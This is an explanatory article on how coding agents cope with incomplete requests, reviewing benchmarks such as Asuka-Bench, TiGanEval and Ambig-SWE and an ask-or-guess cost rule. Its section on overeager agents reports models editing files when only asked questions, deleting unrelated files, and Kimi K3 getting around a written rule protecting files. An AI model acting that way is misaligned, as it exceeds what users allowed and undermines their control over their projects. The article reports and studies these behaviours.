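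Literal models can also apply a correction too narrowly. Anthropic says these two models don't extend an instruction from one item to another unless the user asks. If the salon owner writes "show the price next to the haircut", the colouring treatments may stay without prices. The owner can avoid this by writing "show the price next to every service".

Not every newer model is this restrained. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says that this model, when asked for an open-ended feature, delivers what the user requested "and sometimes more". The same request could therefore produce a sparse dashboard with one model and a crowded one with another. Anthropic gives no figures for how literal each model is. In Tang and colleagues' session logs, the most common complaint about coding agents was that they broke instructions. The guidance is also mainly for developers. Someone who uses a commercial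 app builder may get different results because the builder's own instructions, which the user may never see, also steer the model.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests giving the reason for a request, including who the result is for and what it should let them do. A non-expert can do this without any design vocabulary. The salon owner could write, "I need a dashboard for planning the week. Every Monday I want to see which stylists have free hours, so that I can offer them to regular customers." This request doesn't specify colours, but it makes clear which numbers belong in the large boxes.

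## One-line requests corrected over several rounds

A user who can't describe an app in advance can ask for it in a sentence, look at what comes back, and point out what's wrong until it is right. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) measures how well coding agents build websites this way. It has 50 web projects, most of them small tools, data charts and management systems. The agent sees only an incomplete request for each project. The missing details are in a requirements document that the agent never sees, and 784 tests check the finished sites against these documents.

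### A shopping site and its hidden requirements

One request is for a shopping website with "features such as a product list, shopping cart, and user system". The hidden document adds that shoppers can filter products by category and sort them by price, but cannot order an unavailable product or an out-of-stock variant, such as a particular size.

Of the 784 tests, 129 check that something is there, such as the main parts of the homepage. Another 492 check that features work, for example that choosing a different variant updates the price and stock. The other 163 check unusual situations, such as an impossible quantity in the cart.

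After the agent builds the site, GPT-5.4 opens it in a browser and clicks through the tests. In the paper's example of a failure, the price stays the same when the shopper chooses another variant. GPT-5.4 also plays the user and describes the failures in a plain-language message, and the agent then revises the site. The agent gets three attempts, with feedback after the first and second.

Many of the requests are more detailed than the one for the shopping site. Wang and colleagues had a language model write them and told it to mention every function in the hidden document in no more than 200 words. A request for a page that ranks suppliers mentions sorting, searching, filtering and comparing, and names the columns. The agent has to guess how these features should behave, but not which features to build. The salon owner's sentence leaves out more, including any mention of cancellations.

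A language model also wrote the hidden documents by expanding requests from real users of a web development service and descriptions of existing sites and open-source projects. The shop in this example is therefore not exactly what any real owner wanted. A coding model may find it easier to guess another model's idea of a shop than a real owner's, which would make the first attempts look better than they should.

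### Which failures the agent hears about

Nobody can test whether a larger size changes the price if the page has no way to choose a size. Wang and colleagues therefore arranged each project's tests in a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows lead from each test to the tests that depend on it and never form a loop. The checker runs a test only if the site has met at least half of the expected outcomes of every test that comes before it.

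The feedback covers only tests that ran and failed. If the size selector is missing, it reports the missing selector but not problems with the price, the stock and everything else that depends on it. This should direct the agent to the cause of the problem rather than its consequences.

With these selective reports, four models fixed a larger share of the reported failures on their second attempt than with reports on every failure. The average difference was 10.5 percentage points. But the selective reports also listed fewer failures, and after three attempts, three of the four models had passed more tests with the full reports. GLM-5, for instance, reached 83.6% with full reports and 76.6% with selective ones, and the skipped tests account for only about one point of that gap. The results for full reports come from an earlier version of the study, so something else may also have changed.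 Checking used 18–26% fewer tokens with selective reports, but there is no good evidence that they lead to better sites.

### Three attempts against one

For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave six models the full requirements document and a single attempt. The table shows the four models for which they published exact scores. Each score is the percentage of tests passed, with harder tests counting more.

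| Model | Full document, one attempt | Incomplete request, first attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1 | 55.7 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 49.7 | 80.3 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8 | 41.3 | 60.4 | 70.1 |
| GLM-5 | 50.1 | 40.8 | 66.5 | 76.6 |

All six models scored 9 to 18 points lower on their first attempt from the incomplete request than on their attempt from the full document. By the third attempt, every model had beaten its full-document score, by 8.7 to 26.6 points. The four models in the table had already passed their full-document scores after one feedback message.

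Scores were surprisingly low even when the models had the full document. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 31.9% with it, compared with 44.3% when it had to guess the requirements. The document removed only about 28% of that model's failures, and between 16% and 37% across the four models. Most of the first-attempt failures would probably have happened even with the full document, so much of the feedback was ordinary debugging. Tang and colleagues similarly traced only a minority of the problems in the session logs to underspecified instructions.

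On the supplier page, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 6 of the 16 tests on the first attempt, 11 on the second and 14 on the third. One of the two remaining failures was the comparison of several suppliers on one chart, which the request had explicitly asked for.

### Most tests passed, half the projects finished

The two best combinations of model and agent software passed about 90% of the tests by the third attempt, but completed only 46% and 52% of the projects. A project counts as complete only if it passes all of its tests, about 16 on average. If each test independently had a 90% chance of passing, only 19% of projects would be complete, by the same multiplication used for the salon page. The actual figures are higher because failures tended to occur together in the same projects. The unfinished projects failed about a fifth of their tests on average.

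Unusual situations caused the most trouble. In the combination that completed 52% of projects, GPT-5.4 passed 98.0% of the tests that checked whether something was there, 90.1% of those that checked whether it worked, and 86.0% of those that covered unusual situations. Some failures matter more to a project's owner than others. A shop that sells goods it doesn't have is a serious problem, while a missing placeholder for an empty chart may never bother anyone.

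Wang and colleagues also let Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue for eight attempts, and by the eighth it had passed every test in every project, so the requirements were achievable, at least for one strong model with enough feedback. They take the steady rise in the score as a sign that the feedback didn't break features that used to work. But the scores are cumulative, and they don't specify whether a site had to pass its earlier tests again after each revision. If sites were not retested, the score could never fall, even if a revision broke something.

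Regressions do appear when tests check for them. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked earlier requirements as agents continued to work on the same program, and found that 11.4% of the requirements that had been met were later broken. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 320 successive requests for 32 web apps, found that agents consistently had more trouble fitting a request into the existing app than adding something new.

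### A user who checks everything

The simulated user in Asuka-Bench already has a complete specification and passes on the parts that the agent got wrong, so these results don't show that a user can skip the specification and just complain. In a project about income from rural guesthouses, for example, the simulated user reported that the page didn't highlight the break-even point. The agent learned of the requirement from this feedback but failed to meet it on the next attempt.

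The salon owner has no such document and would have to notice each problem without help. An average project has 48 expected outcomes, so checking them all would take 48 minutes at a minute each. The owner also wouldn't think to check for a requirement they had never heard of, and they may complain about a symptom without stating the rule behind it.

The automated checker is thorough but sometimes wrong. People judged 3,576 outcomes on finished sites, one person per outcome, and the checker agreed with them 93.35% of the time. If the published precision and recall treat "pass" as the positive result, people passed about 96% of the outcomes, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with them more often. On the same assumption, the checker caught only about a third of the roughly 130 outcomes that people failed, and about three quarters of the failures it reported were for things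 that people thought worked. Some projects counted as unfinished may therefore have been finished, and some counted as complete may have had faults.

Simulated users also tend to be easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In a similar test, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that changing only the model that played the user could shift an agent's success rate by nearly nine points. Neither study involved building software, but the same problems could affect Asuka-Bench, which relies on one model, GPT-5.4, for both judging and feedback.

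*WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) offers a little evidence on how much the quality of a real person's feedback matters. Two graduate students tried out web pages that had failed tests and wrote comments for the coding model. One wrote specific observations, such as that a bar on the right wasn't stacked at the bottom, and the model then fixed 62% of the failed tasks. The other wrote vague comments, such as "I think it's fine", and the model fixed 44%. The model also received automatic error messages, and with those alone it fixed 45% on a larger set of projects, so the vague comments apparently added nothing. Two people on four projects are too few to settle the question, but the difference between them is in the direction one would expect.

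Human feedback brought almost no improvement in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026), where two models revised 37 generated websites after people had criticised them. The share of 100 test tasks that an automated user could complete rose by two points for one model and fell by one for the other. The sites already supported most of the tasks, so there was little room to improve, and people may have commented on things the tasks didn't measure, such as layout. Still, the changes were far smaller than the roughly 25 points that a single message typically added in Asuka-Bench.

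### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published Asuka-Bench results for the models released since. The nearest substitute is *Vibe Code Bench*, in which models build web apps from written specifications. When Tran, Nashold and colleagues tested models on 100 specifications, the best model completed 58% of the work. On 3 December 2026, the leaderboard for Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 at 83.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 80.9% and Gemini 4 Neon at 80.2%. The benchmark may have changed between versions, so the rise is approximate.

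If newer models have improved as much at following Asuka-Bench's documents, a single attempt from the full document would leave much less to fix through feedback. The first attempt from an incomplete request would probably improve too, except on preferences that only the user knows. The advantage of three attempts over one from the full document could therefore be much smaller today than in the table.

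### A full document with feedback

The comparison in Asuka-Bench changes both the information given at the start and the number of attempts. A fair test would also include a case where the agent gets the full document and then two rounds of feedback. It would also need real users, who have to find the faults themselves.

Among tests of recent models, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues comes closest to one-line requests corrected over several rounds. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, worked on 61 tasks in existing software projects. In one task, a user of the drawing program Excalidraw asks for connecting lines that follow a shape when somebody drags it, and may later report that a line has stayed behind. Each model worked towards the same final requirements in three different ways.

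| How the agent got the requirements | Average of 12 models | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, one session | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| In stages | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

The percentages are for tasks in which everything worked at the end, including what had worked before. Giving the agent information in stages, without failure reports, added 11 points on average. The agent ended up with no more information than when it got everything at once, but it had more turns to work in and less to do in each. Failure reports added about 12 more points and increased token use by 47%.

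Repairs were much less reliable than in Asuka-Bench. Only 15.4% of failed stages fully recovered within two corrections, whereas the Asuka-Bench models fixed 36–69% of failed tests after one message. Part of the difference comes from a stricter standard, since a stage recovers only when everything requested so far works. Each report also described at most two problems. Most people would probably mention a couple of problems at a time too, so they may need more rounds of correction than the Asuka-Bench results suggest.

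This study didn't test a full document with feedback either, since the agent that got everything at once had only one session. WatchPoint does combine complete task descriptions with feedback, by showing the agent error messages and letting it retry once. GLM-5 completed 25.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 44.5% after the retry. The increase overstates the benefit of feedback, because a project stopped at the first task that failed twice, so one successful retry could open up several more tasks. But it suggests that feedback is still useful when the request is complete.

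Other research found that stating requirements late can do harm. In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents write the software described in 20 machine-learning papers. Claude Code followed the specification more faithfully on 16 of the 20 when it got everything at once instead of gradually, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 14. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49 of 100 freelance jobs rebuilt by Li and colleagues when it settled the requirements before coding, but only 26 when it kept asking questions while coding. The best time to state requirements may also depend on the model. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, GPT models worked more efficiently when they got the requirements at the start, while Claude models did better when they got them later.

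The Asuka-Bench scores allow a rough estimate of the missing comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered about 60% of the missing points after the first feedback message and 40% of the rest after the second. The estimate assumes that the model would repair reported faults at the same rates after starting from the full document, that a less careful user reports only a share r of the failures, and that revisions break nothing. The final score is then 100 − m × (1 − 0.6r) × (1 − 0.4r), where m is the percentage missing after the first attempt.

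| Share of failures the user reports | Incomplete request, two messages | Full document, two messages |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 92% |
| Half | 75% | 82% |
| A quarter | 66% | 76% |

Only the 89% was measured. On these assumptions, the document adds 3 points for a user who catches every failure and 10 for one who misses three in four. Feedback also doesn't have to be very thorough, since a user who starts with the incomplete request needs to report only about 30% of the failures to match the 68.1% from a single attempt with the full document.

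The estimate may overstate the document's benefit, because faults that remain after the model has read every requirement could be harder to repair. It also depends on a careless checker being able to supply a complete document. A salon owner who overlooks most of the failures would probably leave many of the same requirements out of the document.

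## When the user does not know the requirement

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and its owner asks a coding agent to "add a retry module to pay again". The request is sensible and easy to carry out, but the shop's request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. A module that pays again will charge those customers twice.

The owner wants exactly one charge per order but doesn't know that a retry can cause a second charge, so the request doesn't mention it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce TiGanEval, a benchmark published in October 2026. In each task, the user doesn't know some of the requirements, but an agent can work them out from the project's files and records.

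### Stated, inferred and true requirements

A task's true requirements form a set, R = {r₁, …, rₙ}. Each rᵢ is a test that equals 1 if the finished project x passes and 0 if it fails. The outcome, U(x; R), is the product of these values, so one failure makes it 0. For the shop, one test could be whether the software retries a failed payment, and another whether it charges for each order exactly once.

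The user's understanding of R after k rounds of feedback is R̃ₖ, which may be incomplete or wrong. The opening instruction expresses R̃₀, and its contents are the stated requirements. The inferred requirements, R̂ₜ, are the agent's working estimate of R, which starts from the instruction and can change at any step t, for instance when the agent opens a log file. The specification gap is the difference between R̃₀ and R. This notation assumes that users state everything they know. Real requests also leave out things the user knows, so the gap is wider in practice.

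The user can discover a missing requirement after the software is delivered. The agent delivers the retry module, customers complain about double charges, and the owner asks for a fix. If the agent relies on the user this way, each missing requirement has to cause a visible problem before anyone mentions it. The agent can also discover the requirement itself if it reads the payment logs before building anything and sees that the money has already arrived. An agent that executes the instruction literally never does this. Liu and colleagues use the term "outcome alignment" for meeting all the true requirements while the instruction is still incomplete.

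### How often an agent could have known

Liu and colleagues had people read 100 recorded coding sessions from SWE-chat, with about 17 user messages each. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The readers judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

The paper's summary describes that 52% as inferable from the project, but the readers applied a looser standard. They counted a requirement as inferable if it could be inferred from anything earlier in the session, including errors and the results of the agent's own work. For example, a user's request to fix a crash in the first version could count. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an agent could have met half of the missing requirements in its first delivery. The readers also knew what the user later asked for,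 and requirements tend to look obvious once stated.

Feng and colleagues guarded against this kind of hindsight when they classified the 147 later requirements in their benchmark of evolving software projects. AI annotators read the earlier requests and wrote down up to three likely follow-ups before seeing the real one. One of the researchers reviewed every label. The annotators also had to assume that everything requested so far worked, so they could not infer a requirement from an error message.

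By this stricter standard, the earlier requests pointed towards 42 of the 147 requirements (29%). They also specified the expected behaviour precisely enough for an agent to build it early at little risk for only 16 (11%). Another 85 requirements depended on new information. Guessing early was risky for 40 requirements, because it would commit the project to a default, file format or policy that is hard to change.

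The rate is low partly because of how the researchers assembled the tasks. In 32 cases the next request was for a separate feature of the same program, which nobody could have predicted. Without those cases, the share with a foreseeable direction rises to at most 37%. The two counts differ widely mainly because they are based on different definitions of "inferable", and neither covers people who start without a project.

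### Sixty-four tasks with a hidden half

TiGanEval has 40 tasks in software engineering and 24 in research, such as planning a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five true requirements. AI agents drafted the tasks from existing material. They invented a project owner with a partial and possibly mistaken idea of the problem, removed any sentence that stated a missing rule, and left records from which an agent could work the rule out. One invented owner wants to split database commands at every comma, although some values contain commas. Human experts then ran agents on every task and repaired the tasks that leaked an answer or allowed more than one.

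Every task has a full opening instruction, which states all five requirements, and a partial one, which covers 0.7 of them on average. The partial instruction covers none in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

The agent can read and edit files, rerun recorded cases, try experiments and question the owner, played by GPT-5.6 Terra. When the owner doesn't know an answer, they say so and tell the agent to find out from the project. When the agent submits its work, a hidden test checks the five requirements. If the work fails any of them, the owner learns of one consequence, such as an order charged twice, and writes a new message about it. The agent gets up to four submissions with the partial instruction and one with the full instruction.

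In another condition, the agent received the partial instruction and was told to follow it literally. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each of the eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full instruction, one submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, fourth submission | Literal, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 3.1 |
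| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 3.1 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 18.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 9.4 |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 |

With the partial instruction, the share of tasks these models passed on the first submission fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. The drop is this large partly because missing one requirement fails the whole task. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 64.1% to 10.9% of tasks, but the share of individual requirements it met fell only from 88.8% to 48.8%. The partial instructions covered about 14% of the requirements, so the model met many that they left out, either by inferring them or because any sensible program would meet them.

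The size of the fall also depends partly on how the tasks were built. An AI agent checked that each task distinguished the full instruction from the partial one, and returned defective tasks for repair. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare models, but not to measure how much an ordinary user loses by writing a short request.

### Evidence or orders

On the first submission, agents that treated the instruction as evidence met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements than agents that executed it literally. After four submissions, they were still 7 to 24 points ahead. The two groups differed only in their standing instructions. The first group was told that the owner might be wrong about causes and that they should inspect the project, replay its records and run experiments. The second group was told to leave unmet requirements alone even if meeting them would improve the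 project.

The comparison is between allowing an agent to infer and forbidding it to, and few users would forbid it. An agent given neither instruction would probably perform somewhere in between. Adding "my description may be incomplete, so check the records" to an ordinary request is therefore likely to gain less than 16 to 34 points, though the sentence is easy to add.

Liu and colleagues also tested plan mode, in which the agent could run experiments and question the owner before writing the plan. None of the three models completed more tasks this way. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 3.1%, Kimi K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. These drops are three tasks and two tasks, which could be chance. The share of individual requirements met is better evidence. It fell by over 13 points for Kimi and by 11 for DeepSeek, while repeated runs of DeepSeek without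 a plan typically differed by only one or two points.

The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered part of the task, and carried it out without anyone reading it first. The experiment therefore does not measure the benefit of having users review the plan. In the recorded sessions, users often objected before the agent carried out its plan. A shop owner who read "if there is no reply after ten seconds, charge the card again" might well see the danger. The result does, however, count against the idea that an agent will discover hidden requirements merely because it has to plan first.

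### The symptom and the rule

In TiGanEval, feedback raised every frontier model's success rate, but none did as well as it had with the full instruction. In Asuka-Bench, by contrast, the simulated user reported every test that ran and failed, and models with this feedback scored higher than they had with the full document. The owner in TiGanEval reports only one consequence at a time, and an agent has four submissions, so it can receive at most three such messages. An agent that first meets one of five requirements and fixes only what the owner reports will end up meeting four.

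The shortfall was also much larger in research than in software. On the software tasks, Kimi K3 completed 82.5% by the fourth submission, compared with 90.0% with the full instruction, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 85.0% compared with 97.5%. On the research tasks, Kimi K3 completed 20.8% compared with 50.0%. Running a program often reveals an unmet software requirement, but an experiment that lacks a proper control can run without errors, so the agent has to find that requirement by reading.

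After the owner reported a problem, the frontier models met the requirement behind it on their next submission in only 45% of cases. They met it one submission later in another 15%, and in the remaining 40% they met it in neither submission. But in 84% of those unresolved cases, the same model had met the requirement when the full instruction spelled it out, so the models could usually write the code once they had the rule.

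One task involves a program that receives data over a network connection. The owner reports that a connection stayed open after one response had ended, and that repeated cases could use up all the available connections. The full rule is broader than the report, because the program must close the connection exactly once whether the response finishes, fails or is abandoned halfway. It must also never read from the connection afterwards, and must raise an error if something tries to read the same response again. An agent can fix the reported case and pass a test for it, but still break the rule everywhere else.

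Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with the partial instruction and assigned each a main cause. Some of these attempts were by four small models that are not in the table above.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own instead of the one the project documents | 25% |
| The agent's own run displayed the fault, but no repair followed | 21% |
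| The agent repaired the reported case and missed the rule | 11% |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief against the records | 10% |
| The agent never ran the check that would have exposed the problem | 5% |
| A repair broke a requirement that the agent had already met | 4% |
| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same action | 24% |

In the paper's audit, repairing only the reported consequence accounts for 11% of failures, well behind two other kinds, although the paper at one point calls it the most common. In those two, which together account for 46%, the agent overrode or ignored decisive evidence that was in the project or on its screen. A better fault report may not help much in such cases. Most of the failures came from the small models.

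An agent may also notice a requirement and choose not to act on it. *TestJack* (2026), a study of faults in coding benchmarks, points out that training with automatic tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover, and that the software around an agent often includes instructions to make minimal changes. This could explain why some agents displayed a fault and didn't repair it, though in TiGanEval their instructions encouraged them to look beyond the request.

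A task about a nightly check of a company's computer settings shows the difference between a symptom and a rule. The owner complained of seeing several open records for one continuing problem. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had met one of the five requirements, looked up how the project identifies records and adopted the same scheme. This removed the duplicates and also met a requirement about closing records, which no message had mentioned. Two messages later, the model had met all five requirements.

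GPT-5.6 Sol had started ahead, meeting two requirements. It removed the duplicates the owner had described, and the owner then reported another symptom of the same broken rule. Sol rechecked its work against its own interpretation and twice submitted unchanged files. It still met two requirements at the end. The owner was only told about the most important failure, so never mentioned the others to Sol.

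### Reporting a fault

Suppose two of the salon's customers arrive at the same time for the same stylist, and the owner writes, "Anna had two customers at ten on Friday." The agent might block new bookings for an occupied slot but still let customers move an existing appointment into one. The owner knows the rule and could add, "A stylist can never have two customers at once, whether the booking is new, moved or entered by my staff." The Friday example is still worth including because it gives the agent a case to reproduce.

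The shop owner with the double charges may not know what rule to write. They can still describe what happened and ask the agent to work out which rule was broken and check the records for other ways of breaking it. If the owner suggests a cause, it helps to say that it is a guess, since agents sometimes follow an owner's mistaken belief even when the records contradict it.

TiGanEval supports this advice indirectly but didn't test it. The simulated owner was told to describe what they saw and what should be different, without listing conditions, so the study didn't compare reports that state a rule with reports that don't. Feng and colleagues found that when a user supplied a requirement that depended on new information, agents implemented it in their first response in 77.3% of cases. That is well above the 45% for reported consequences in TiGanEval, but the tasks and models differ, and the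 77.3% figure doesn't measure whether earlier requirements still worked.

After a repair, the owner should try a case other than the one they reported. The agent has probably tested the reported case already, though perhaps not the way a customer would use the page. In three quarters of the unsuccessful runs that Feng and colleagues examined, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user does or had tested a stand-in for the real component.

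### From project records to a blank page

The simulated owner is consistent. When Liu and colleagues had the model rewrite 30 of its messages five times each, 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the owner had observed. TiGanEval takes every consequence from a prepared list, and the owner learns of one after each failed submission, whereas a real owner might not notice the double charges until a customer's bank calls.

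The larger difference is that TiGanEval was built so that the files, or an experiment the agent could run, would reveal every missing requirement and support only one answer. A salon owner who asks for a new booking page may have no files. The agent then has only general knowledge, which might well cover preventing double charges but not this salon's opening hours.

The owner can supply some evidence, however. An agent could infer from a spreadsheet of last year's appointments that nobody comes in on Mondays, that three stylists work in parallel and that colouring takes two hours, including details the owner would never have thought to write down. TiGanEval did not test this, and past appointments can mislead, for instance if the salon closed on Mondays only because a stylist was ill.

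### Doing more than the user wanted

An agent that looks for unstated requirements may also do things nobody wanted. TiGanEval can't measure this risk because its score counts only the five requirements. An unwanted addition lowers the score only if it breaks one of them.

In the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, agents went beyond the request in about a tenth of the episodes. Often the agent treated a question as permission to change the code, or a narrow task as a reason to add new infrastructure. In 39% of the episodes where agents went beyond the request, they had also misread what the user meant.

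In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had an AI play the user in continuations of 100 real sessions, asking only questions, such as why something was slow. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When one user asked whether a step would create a duplicate task, Kimi agreed that it would, changed three files and added something the user had never mentioned. The counts include edits to comments and documents, and a human checker who disregarded those would have confirmed only about half of the cases.

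Kimi K3 also gained the most from inferring requirements in TiGanEval, improving by 34 points, while GPT-5.6 Terra gained 22.5. Two models are too few to establish that the same tendency produces both results, but it would be a natural side effect of training an agent to take initiative.

Other evidence suggests that agents can infer missing requirements without also adding unwanted ideas. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, removed necessary information from 89 tasks and hid it in places where the agent would come across it, such as a code comment. They put an irrelevant instruction beside each useful clue. Among the tasks that it could do with complete instructions and in which it had seen the clue, GPT-5.5 solved 85%, but it ignored only 27% of the irrelevant instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved slightly fewer tasks, 77%, but ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions.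 Both models are now several releases old, and obeying a stray instruction isn't quite the same as having an unwanted idea.

Users can also set limits. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents took unrequested actions, such as deleting unrelated files. When they removed the sentences that defined what the agent was allowed to touch, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. Limits don't always hold, though. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against changing protected files, two models stopped changing them entirely, but Kimi K3 still got around the protection in 13 of 100 sessions.

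When an agent finds something the user didn't ask about, it can often mention it instead of ignoring it or acting on it without permission. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's instructions for its own models, says they should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It says a model fixing one bug should point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. Anthropic's models may not always follow these instructions.

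In the payment example, checking whether the money has arrived before charging again is part of building a retry module that works. Refunding customers whom the shop charged twice last month would go beyond the request, even if the logs clearly identify them. The agent should tell the owner about these customers and leave the refunds to the owner.

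## Asking first or assuming

When a request leaves something open, an agent can guess or ask. A right guess costs nothing. After a wrong one, the user has to notice the mistake, describe it, wait for the repair and check the result. A question takes some of the user's time whatever the answer is. To waste as little of that time as possible, the agent should ask when

p × C > q

where p is the chance that the guess is wrong, C is the cost of putting a wrong guess right, and q is the cost of the question.

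Suppose the salon's agent doesn't know whether a booking should be confirmed immediately or wait for the owner's approval. Reading and answering the question takes the owner two minutes, and correcting a wrong guess takes 15. If the agent guesses right 90% of the time, guessing takes an average of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 minutes of the owner's time, so it should guess. If it guesses right only 70% of the time, the average rises to 4.5 minutes, and it should ask. Asking saves the owner time when the chance of a wrong guess is above 2/15, or about 13%.

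C varies far more than q. Fixing a button in the wrong colour takes a minute. If the page shows customers' telephone numbers to people who shouldn't have them, and the owner finds out a month later, the repair and the apologies could take ten hours. Even a 1% chance of that mistake would then waste six minutes on average, which is more time than the question takes.

The rule assumes that the user can answer. If a is the chance of a useful answer, the agent should ask when a × p × C > q. With a 20% chance of a wrong guess, asking the question about approval saves three minutes on average and takes two if the owner is certain to understand it, so the agent should ask. If the owner has only an even chance of understanding it, asking saves a minute and a half on average, so the agent should guess.

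In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) apply value-of-information theory to the decision to ask. The theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s and covers when it is worthwhile to learn something before acting. To use it, an agent has to estimate p, its own chance of being wrong. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how incomplete a request is from 0 to 1, and must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference about at least one open choice. This is easy to apply, but a single threshold doesn't take C into account, so the agent treats the colour of a button and the telephone numbers alike. The rating can also be wrong. Richter and Papadakis found that a model's attempts often all agree on the same mistaken reading, and in that case the model is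 unlikely to rate itself as uncertain.

### Bug reports with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much coding agents gain by asking. The study started from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real GitHub issues (reports of a bug or a wanted change) from 12 Python projects. Human annotators had judged each issue complete enough to solve, and automatic tests check the solutions.

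GPT-4o then summarised every issue, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much detail that a coding agent could not solve it. On average, a summary kept about 18% of the original's words and 9% of its names. Each agent worked under three conditions.

| Condition | What the agent received | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue and the developers' discussion of it | None |
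| Hidden | The summary | None |
| Interaction | The summary | Up to three exchanges with a simulated user |

GPT-4o also played the user. It had the original issue, the discussion and the names of the files that needed changing, and it had to reply "I don't have that information" to any question these didn't answer. In the interaction condition, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back helpful details and to ask for them. Without such a prompt, the models almost never asked.

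Asking helped all six models, and raised the success rate by up to 74% over the hidden condition. After asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. These are shares of the full score, although the paper in one place describes the 80% as a share of the gap between the hidden and full-issue scores. For example, an agent that solves 30% of issues from the summary, 40% after asking and 50% from the full issue has reached 80% of its full score but closed only half of the gap.

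Asking questions didn't save the agents any work. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't. It partly made up for missing details by searching the code and trying several solutions. This was so expensive that the researchers ran the model on only 100 issues in the hidden condition.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed more from their summaries than programmers usually leave out of an issue. Real issues that annotators had judged incomplete contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the fault than the summaries did. A salon owner's sentence has none of these, so the summaries resemble a non-expert's request in that respect. The simulated user is a much poorer match for a non-expert because it can name the file that needs changing, which few salon owners could do.

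### Noticing that something is missing

In a second experiment, each agent received either the full issue or the summary and had to decide whether to ask questions. The researchers tried three prompts. The neutral one allowed questions if anything was unclear, the moderate one told the agent to check carefully for missing details, and the strong one added that success depended on having those details. The table shows how often each model made the right decision, asking when given the summary and not asking when given the full issue. A model that always or never asks scores 50%.

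| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything. With the moderate and strong prompts, Llama asked about nearly everything, including more than 90% of the complete issues. Claude Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt behaved most sensibly, but it still failed to ask about 18% of the summaries. Telling an agent to ask more helps with some models but has no effect or does harm with others. The summaries were so much shorter and vaguer than the originals that the test should have been easy.

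All six models are old, but later ones had similar trouble. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary facts in each task and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the facts and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. The researchers chose tasks that agents could almost never complete by guessing, so the drop would be smaller for requests where a sensible guess is often right.

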